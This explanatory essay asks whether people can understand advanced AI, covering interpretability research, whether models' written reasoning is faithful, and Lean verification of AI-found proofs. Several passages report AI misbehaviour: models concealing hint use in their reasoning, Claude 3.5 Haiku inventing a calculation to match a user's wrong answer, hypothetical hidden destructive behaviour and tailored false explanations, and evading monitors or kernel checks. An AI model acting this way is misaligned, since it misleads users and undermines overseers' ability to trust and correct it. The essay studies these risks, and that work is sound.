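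Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all be true at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. Their result is an inequality. Leaving out a constant and some small terms, it is

average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answers

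An AI's surprise is low when it assigned a high probability to the right answer, so low surprise means good performance. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. Suppose the right answers average 1,000 bits of complexity and the AI's surprise averages 200 bits. Then a faithful explanation of how it responds to a question must average about 800 bits, or roughly 115 characters of plain text.

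The theorem relies on a demanding definition of "completely faithful", under which a fixed program must be able to use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone liked. Suzuki and Wang also admit that nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is, as they define complexity, so it is a hypothesis that tasks such as conversation are complex enough for the theorem to matter.

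The inequality is also weaker than it looks. An answer can't be much more complex than its own length, since a program could contain the answer and print it. If a chatbot's answers are a page long, the inequality never requires more than about a page of explanation, which people can read. A faithful explanation of a chatbot may well have to be vastly longer, but this theorem doesn't prove that. Either way, Suzuki and Wang sensibly advise developers to explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that every explanation leaves something out.

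### Rats, ants and people

The philosophical argument for thoughts beyond human reach applies even to short ones. In a 1989 article on the mind–body problem, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. Noam Chomsky gives the example of a rat that can't learn a maze in which the right turn depends on prime numbers, however long it has, because it can't form the concept of a prime. McGinn thought that humans are closed in the same way to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness. He thought the explanation was nothing magical and might be obvious to a different sort of mind.

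This is plausible because humans are animals too. Their brains evolved to solve particular problems, and every other species seems to have limits that learning can't overcome. It would be surprising if humans, the first species to wonder about such limits, had none. But McGinn's own example, how brains produce consciousness, is weak evidence, because people have failed to solve many problems for centuries and then solved them. Unlike a rat, which can't ask about prime numbers, humans can also at least ask the question.

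In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer uses a series of imaginary memoirs by humans to ask what would happen if ants could make humans serve them. In one, the ants have made humans enjoy killing anteaters, so the humans breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them for pleasure. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

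Other ants are more careful, and allow only actions ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans are allowed to lead infected ants away from the colony but not to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It has decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case, since they would have to stop being ants to understand the question.

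These stories are useful because most stories about misguided AI, such as the paperclip maximiser, involve plans that people understand once they hear them. Conitzer points out that a human writer can't give examples of options that no human could think of, so he uses an analogy. But the analogy assumes the point in dispute, that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above ants, as he openly acknowledges. He also doubts that humans can learn everything important, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But they can calculate with the theory very accurately, and engineers have used it to build lasers and transistors. If a superintelligence's ideas were only as hard as quantum physics, people could do a lot with them.

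### Could people learn to understand anything?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and the right tools. On this view, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not have a kind of thought that people could never understand.

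Yampolskiy bases part of his case for incomprehensibility on a ranking of computing machines, in which some can solve problems that others can't. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long expressions, because there may be more open brackets than it can count. A machine that also has an unlimited stack can keep track of them. But no machine that people know how to build can solve problems that a Turing machine can't, and a person with enough paper can do whatever a Turing machine does. Turing wrote that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine", as Alfonseca and colleagues note.

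But a person could carry out every step without understanding the result, as with the printout of a chess engine's search. Deutsch therefore also needs people to be able to form whatever concepts an explanation requires. He argues that believing parts of the world are closed to human understanding is no better than believing in the supernatural. That doesn't follow, because prime numbers are beyond a rat's understanding without being supernatural.

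He has better support in the history of science. Nobody in 1600 had the concept of an electromagnetic field, but students with much the same brains now learn it in school. People build new concepts out of old ones and pass them on in writing, which ants and rats don't do. No one has found a subject that some minds understand but no human can learn, however well taught. But until now there have been no cleverer minds to find one. People can now start to test this on proofs that AI systems produce.

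Limits of memory and lifespan are a harder obstacle to human understanding. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading English day and night for a year would take in about four billion bits. A neural network with seven billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at only four bits per parameter. Reading it once would take seven years without sleep. Nobody could remember it either, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, which is at most 233,000 bits.

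Deutsch answers that people can make up for slow reading and poor memory with computers and with one another's help. Large projects already work this way, and probably no single person understands every part of an airliner. This works because engineers can divide an airliner into parts and describe each one briefly to the people working on the others. Seven thousand people could divide up the numbers in that neural network and read them all within a day, but none of them would understand the network any better. Whether help from others is enough depends on whether the problem can be divided up well.

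Even if Deutsch is right that humans could understand a superintelligence's plan given enough time, they might not have enough time. The plan might take scientists fifty years to understand, and someone might have to approve or stop it within hours. For that person, it makes little difference whether the plan is incomprehensible in principle.

### How much do people need to understand?

Both of Yampolskiy's definitions require complete accuracy, which people almost never have. Forecasters can warn a town about a storm three days ahead, even though they can't follow every gust of wind. Economists know that a government that prints money fast enough will cause high inflation, without being able to trace every purchase. Nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics make people unconscious, but anaesthetists give them every day because they know which doses work and which signs mean trouble.

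Engineers often ignore nearly all the detail and still get a reliable answer. Nobody could say where every water molecule in a boiler is, but an engineer can work out whether the boiler will burst from the pressure and the strength of the walls. Similarly, people might not understand a superintelligence's design for a power station but still be able to find out whether it had lied about the station's purpose. Questions about whether a system is deceiving people, or would let them switch it off, may have much simpler answers than questions about how it thinks.

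An engineer can ignore the details of individual molecules in a boiler because they average out. The details left out of a simple account of a superintelligence may not, and if the system had something to hide, it would be in those details. A program that squares numbers correctly but does something destructive on one input would pass almost any test. Yampolskiy adds that an advanced AI could invent a false explanation to suit the listener's abilities. People would therefore need ways of checking the system that don't depend on what it tells them, which is one reason researchers are trying to work out what happens inside today's networks.

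People can sometimes guarantee how a system will behave without understanding it at all. Melo and colleagues describe a network that looks at a picture and gives the probability that it shows a cat. The network might produce a number above one or below zero. If its designers add a final step that forces the number to be between zero and one, they can be sure that every output will be in that range without knowing what any of the network's weights do. Guaranteeing that a system won't cause harm is much harder, because someone has to define harm in terms that a program can check.

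Conitzer's ants could not have written a rule against anteater farms, because they had no concept of a farm. They could perhaps have written a rule that no more ants should die than before the humans came, which would only require some way of counting dead ants. People could write similar rules for a superintelligence whose plans they did not understand. But they would only see that such a rule had been broken once the harm had begun, which would be too late if the first sign of the plan was that everyone died.

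## How much do developers understand of the AI systems they have now?

Developers know far more about how they make AI systems than about how the finished systems work. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's Claude models, writes of such systems on its research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. Researchers understand some parts of today's systems but disagree sharply about how large those parts are.

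### Billions of numbers that nobody chose

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, units called neurons multiply the incoming numbers by numbers called weights, add up the results and apply a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

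Anyone who has the weights can read all of them and could do any single step on a calculator. But nobody chose their values. Developers start with random weights, show the model some text and measure how badly it predicted each token. This measure is the loss, L. They then change every weight w slightly:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If increasing a weight would make the predictions worse, ∂L/∂w is positive and the weight goes down. Computers repeat this for billions of weights over trillions of tokens. The rule contains nothing about grammar, geography or chess. Nobody wrote the model's procedures for dealing with them, which are somewhere in the weights.

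This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they write that AIs are "grown, not crafted". Stockfish's scoring has also been grown since its developers replaced their own rules with a trained network. The phrase correctly describes where the procedure comes from, although developers choose the network's layout, the training text and the behaviour they reward. But people might still be able to work out the procedure afterwards. Nobody designed the human heart, yet doctors know quite well how it pumps blood. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare training to evolution, a simple process that produces very intricate mechanisms, and hope their tools will do for AI what the microscope did for biology.

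### From neurons to features

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a network produce its outputs, and its simplest tool is the probe. To find out whether a model detects that a text is in French, for example, researchers run it on thousands of French and non-French passages and record the activity of the neurons in one layer. Then they train a very small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the recordings alone. If the classifier also works on new passages, the layer's activity contains information about whether a text is in French. Sometimes the classifier needs only one neuron, and sometimes it needs a combination. But a probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, and it doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce its outputs.

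Ideally, developers would read a network's neurons directly, but many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with nothing obvious in common. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

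A network could fit three concepts into two neurons, for example, by using three arrows at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The numbers in brackets are the activities of the two neurons. The network measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's current activity by the concept's number for that neuron and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −½ for B and C, so a rule that ignores negative results recovers A perfectly. If A and B are both present, the activities add up to (½, √3/2), which gives ½ for A, ½ for B and −1 for C. The network detects the right concepts, but only at half strength. Sharing neurons in this way therefore works best when few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of text, since most passages have nothing to do with Texas, rabbits or tax law. But someone who watched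 only the first neuron would see it react to all three concepts.

Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to undo this mixing. Researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to learn a long list of directions, called features, and to rebuild each recorded pattern of activity x from only a few of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of a feature and each a is its strength, which is nearly always zero. Training keeps both the error and the total strength of the features low. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a label, such as "Texas".

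Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and check whether each one was safe. The 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weaker versions of the theory behind this plan are probably true, but that strong versions are probably false.

Labels are partly guesses, so researchers test them by turning a feature up or down while the model is running and seeing how the output changes. If turning down the "Texas" feature makes no difference to what the model writes about Texas, either the label is wrong or the model doesn't rely on that feature there. Preliminary work in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing it will change the model's behaviour.

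### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues combined these tools to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the beginning of a sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly added "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

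To find out, Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement model, which imitates the original but has 30 million features in place of the original's neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes how to build one. The replacement copies the original's attention patterns, which move information from one word to another, without explaining them. It also includes an error term wherever its numbers differ from the original's. For this one sentence, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, and kept the links that mattered most in what they call an attribution graph. In it, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that make the model say "Austin". The graph shows some shortcut reasoning alongside these two steps.

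The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then used the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the "California" features, and swapped these in for the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have worked.

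This is strong evidence about how the model completed a nine-word sentence. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and their prompts were not a random sample of what people ask. Even where they succeeded, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

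Some of the findings surprised the researchers. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet in which the first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model had not planned or the features didn't capture the plan.

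The method was also slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas modern models may write thousands of words of reasoning. If 30 words took two hours and the effort grew only in proportion to the length, 3,000 words would take 200 hours.

For safety, the incompleteness of Lindsey and colleagues' method matters more than the resources it takes. They say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

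### Do models write down their real reasons?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than tracing features. But the model produces this text the same way it produces any other, so it may not describe what led to the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it does.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also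 trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

These models date from early 2025 and could use the hints without working anything out. Written reasoning seems more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, as Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). It may therefore be a poor guide to why a model chose B in a quiz but a better one to how the model is carrying out a long project.

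Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning didn't match its internal computation. A user asked the model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. Its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a number that would fit. Someone who read only the written steps would have seen an ordinary calculation.

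A newer method can detect some reasoning that a model never writes down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. The researchers took a thousand texts and measured how small changes to the numbers in each layer affected the tokens the model would produce at that point or later. They averaged these effects into one table of numbers for each layer. Applying a table to the model's current activity gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest scores show which words the model is ready to produce, whether or not it ever does.

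When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence. These unspoken words seem to be part of the model's reasoning, because when the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but struggled to do more complex reasoning without writing it out. The lens also showed unspoken words about manipulation during safety tests, but it is harder to say whether it could expose a system that was hiding its aims.

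The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It also can't detect most of the model's features.

Before these methods existed, most AI researchers expected the problem to last. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 912 of them estimated how likely it was that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20 per cent thought this more likely than not. For 2043, the median estimate was an even chance that *some* leading systems could be trusted to explain themselves accurately, but that is an easier condition to meet.

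### The dispute over neurons

The main laboratories have taken different approaches since then. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work directly on particular safety problems and measure whether its methods helped. Anthropic has continued to work on dictionaries, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

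OpenAI has tried building networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small models in which nearly every weight was zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. They could then find the complete circuit for a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code. But these models need much more computing power to match the ability of ordinary ones, so the method is not yet practical for leading systems.

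In 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at the start-up Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on ordinary neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he re-examines the evidence that had convinced him and the rest of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. One example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share.

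Cammarata blames most of the other confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on weak tools and on a design that overloaded the later layers. Researchers had found almost no neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret. Engineers have since improved the design of such networks to help their deep layers learn. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data, these improvements make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

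*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper in November by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports this with measurements on language models. They used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons, then tested whether the descriptions could predict when each neuron would fire. They conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. They could remove the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, according to testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these methods work on their models, because the designs are secret, but thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over.

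A small rise in the loss is encouraging, but the loss is an average, so removing the activations behind a rare and destructive behaviour would hardly change it. Researchers would then have a simpler model that lacked the behaviour they most needed to know about.

Other researchers are divided about Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and did nothing to make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's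 work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership.

"Most neurons" and "less than 0.01 per cent" probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Someone could know when every neuron fires and still not know how the neurons together lead a model to refuse a request or find a proof. That depends on how they affect one another, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. Most of those pairs may not matter, but researchers still have to find out which ones do. They also have no agreed way to measure how much of a network people understand, so Hilton's figure is best read as an informed judgement.

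### Do more capable systems become easier to understand?

In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, the safety researcher predicted that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they became more powerful. A system that does one narrow task can rely on features that people don't use because they are useful for nothing else. Shah gave the example of neurons in image classifiers that seemed to detect "lemon tennis balls". A system that deals with the whole world needs features that work almost everywhere, such as objects, causes, three-dimensional space, wanting and deceiving. People use these concepts because they are useful, so a capable AI should learn them too.

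One of the interviewers asked why such a system wouldn't go past human concepts to better ones. Shah replied, "I think they would eventually," but he expected AIs to pass through something like our concepts first. He also thought people should aim to ensure the safety of AIs about ten times as intelligent as humans, and then ask those AIs to help with what came next. He acknowledged that much of this was intuition.

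Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that more intelligent systems would be harder to understand. Such systems might use even more features that humans can't understand, and might use the ones we share, such as deception, in ways we couldn't follow. This argument relies partly on Yampolskiy's impossibility results, but those concern perfect explanations, so they don't show whether useful explanations will become easier or harder to find. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also write that any explanation would be insufficient "by definition", which assumes what they are trying to prove.

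Shah accepts that AI concepts would eventually go beyond ours, so the two sides mainly disagree about when this would happen. They therefore also disagree about whether people would first have AIs that were both understandable and capable enough to help.

Some evidence from the models studied so far supports Shah's view. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for an idea whichever language it is reading, and that these shared features are more common in it than in a smaller, less capable model. This fits the idea that more capable models learn more general concepts, but the study compared only two models. Cammarata's results suggest that a very large network can be interpretable. However, his most striking figure comes from changing a network's design while keeping its size and training data the same, so it mainly shows that interpretability depends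 on design.

Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that fits Yampolskiy's side better. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even when the model was responding to something simple, and they expect a model's mechanisms to become harder to guess in advance as models improve. Shah could be right about the concepts but wrong about the overall trend. A system might build its plans entirely from ideas that people know, but combine too many of them for anyone to follow.

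Researchers would also find it hard to recognise a concept beyond human understanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines an "alien concept" as one that affects what a model does and that humans are fundamentally unable to understand. Concepts that people lack now but could learn don't count. The paper sets out the conjecture that there are no alien concepts. A feature that researchers can't label may be an alien concept, or their tools may have blurred an ordinary one. So although the graphs explained only a quarter of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, the other three-quarters don't necessarily involve ideas beyond human understanding.

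Labels can also make a model look more familiar than it is. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas. That detail didn't matter for naming the capital, but it could matter a lot on another prompt, and someone who relied on the short label would miss it.

None of the models in these studies was better than the best humans at nearly everything. If Shah is right, they are all at the stage where systems become easier to understand, so measuring them can't show where that stage ends.

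### What better interpretability would and wouldn't change

These findings are about opacity of mechanism, which is only partial in current systems. Researchers can explain some computations well enough to change the model's answer as intended. They have made less progress on the other kinds of inscrutability. The Jacobian lens produces a list of words that sometimes gives a clue to what a model is trying to do, but the list isn't a reliable account of the model's goals. No one has shown that today's models have reasons that people couldn't understand if they heard them.

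Even if people completely understood how a superintelligence worked, they might not be able to predict what it would do, just as they can understand Stockfish's search and still fail to guess its next move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a much more sophisticated agent might consider options no human would think of, so it could remain hard to predict even if people understood, at some level, how it worked. He still thinks the present lack of understanding matters, because it could be an important difference between AI and other technologies.

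Better interpretability would, however, weaken one part of the case for doom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases its forecast of extinction on the field's "current technical understanding or methods", so the forecast would no longer apply as stated if that understanding improved enough. Shah, who now leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Wiblin in December 2025 that researchers can already make repeated attempts at solving interpretability.

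What developers learn from today's networks may not carry over to a superintelligence with a different design. Engineers accidentally made InceptionV1's last layer readable through changes they introduced for other reasons. Later changes could unintentionally make networks harder to read.

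## When AI outperforms experts, can people understand what it has done?

People can often understand at least part of what it has done, but they can now also be sure that a result is right long before anyone understands it. AI programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Experts have studied the moves and the proofs, which provides some evidence of how well people understand a superior system's work once they can examine it.

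Understanding a result can mean checking that it is right, following each step that leads to it, or grasping why it works. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Someone can have a computer check a proof of this and learn only that the proof is valid. Someone who knows algebra can follow the proof: if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Drawing the numbers as dots helps show why it works, because each new odd number forms an L-shaped border around two sides of the last square and makes the next square. Many people who can do the algebra have never seen this drawing, which a child can understand without any algebra.

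### Learning from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, so it is a good place to look for ideas that people don't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted some of its ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025.

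Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse lines it had considered. They kept a direction, which they called a concept, only if it passed two tests. A second, weaker network had to get better at new positions after training on examples of the concept, and the concept had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on new positions of the same kind afterward.

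Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that humans lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This is reasonable for the concepts they taught, although they taught only four grandmasters and some of the improvement may have come from practice. It is less convincing for the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge, because the researchers had already discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn. The grandmasters also learned from moves, without an explanation in words. They got better at finding the right move, but a player can do that by developing a feel for a position, without being able to explain why the move is right.

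The evidence from Go covers far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for every human move.

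Professionals began making significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were absent from earlier records, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

So people can clearly use what a superhuman program has found, but it is harder to tell how much they understood. A professional can memorise a program's surprising move at home and be the first human to play it in a tournament. A program can also immediately flag a move as bad without explaining why, and players will improve if they stop playing it.

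### How Lean lets people trust a proof they haven't read

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. About 45 per cent of them came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. No researcher can personally verify every result, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, so mathematicians needed something like Lean even before AI.

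To use Lean, you write a theorem in its programming language, followed by a proof made up of very small steps. A part of Lean called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by a fixed rule, from the axioms, the definitions or something the kernel has already accepted. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you have to name a number that gives the sum when doubled. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, you can name m + n, and the kernel confirms that 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n. Confirming that the number works takes no insight, even in a hard proof where finding it may take a genius.

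Anyone who trusts the kernel therefore needs to read only the theorem. In *We have proof automation now*, the software engineer Langley (2026) writes that, at least in theory, "once the statement is correct, the contents of its ...". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs OpenAI provided and checking that they were internally consistent, and cheerfully admits to understanding none of them.

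But people do have to read the theorem carefully. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as a statement, though nobody will be able to prove it.

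Buzzard lists four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

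Even checking independently that a proof compiles can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a 96-core computer.

Kernel bugs became a more serious worry in 2026, because AI models got very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes the response. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a proof that exploits a bug can get through only if it can exploit one in every kernel. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The official Lean kernel has checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people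 feared AI agents would look for a bug instead of writing a real proof, but he has not yet seen one try this without being told to.

### Proofs that people understood quickly

Some AI results are easy to check by hand. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that fit in a single social media post. The conjecture held that a function made from polynomials can always be reversed if a certain measure of how it stretches space is the same everywhere and not zero. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, this measure is −2 everywhere for Alpöge's function, but the function sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Anyone who can do the algebra can follow every step without learning why such a function exists.

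A proof about colouring the plane is nearly the opposite, because people can grasp its main idea without following the details. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point on an infinite sheet so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours were not enough. OpenAI's model showed that five are not enough either.

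The computer scientist Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected the model to have found a larger network. Instead, the model proved that if any colouring with five colours worked, a well-behaved one would also work, and then that no well-behaved one does. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings, but using them to rule out every colouring was new. Gasarch explained this on a blog five days after OpenAI posted the paper.

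Experts also quickly understood OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI announced it on 6 October, and number theorists had made sense of it by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof connects existing concepts in previously hidden ways, though mathematicians had long expected it to require new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It also relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, which must have helped them understand it.

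These cases support the view that people can learn whatever a cleverer mind discovers. But they are the ones experts chose to explain, out of hundreds of results that arrived at the same time. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that results may arrive faster than people can review and process them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

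### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis itself is a much harder test. It holds, roughly, that the distribution of prime numbers always stays fairly close to a known pattern. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day to check, although the mathematician Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking a major proof usually takes months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several kernels accepted the proof.

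Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Alpöge did not release a readable paper, at first because of how long it would have been. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later gave the length as 60,000 pages and called the earlier figure of more than 250,000 a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at twenty pages a day would take more than eight years. McBurnett quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

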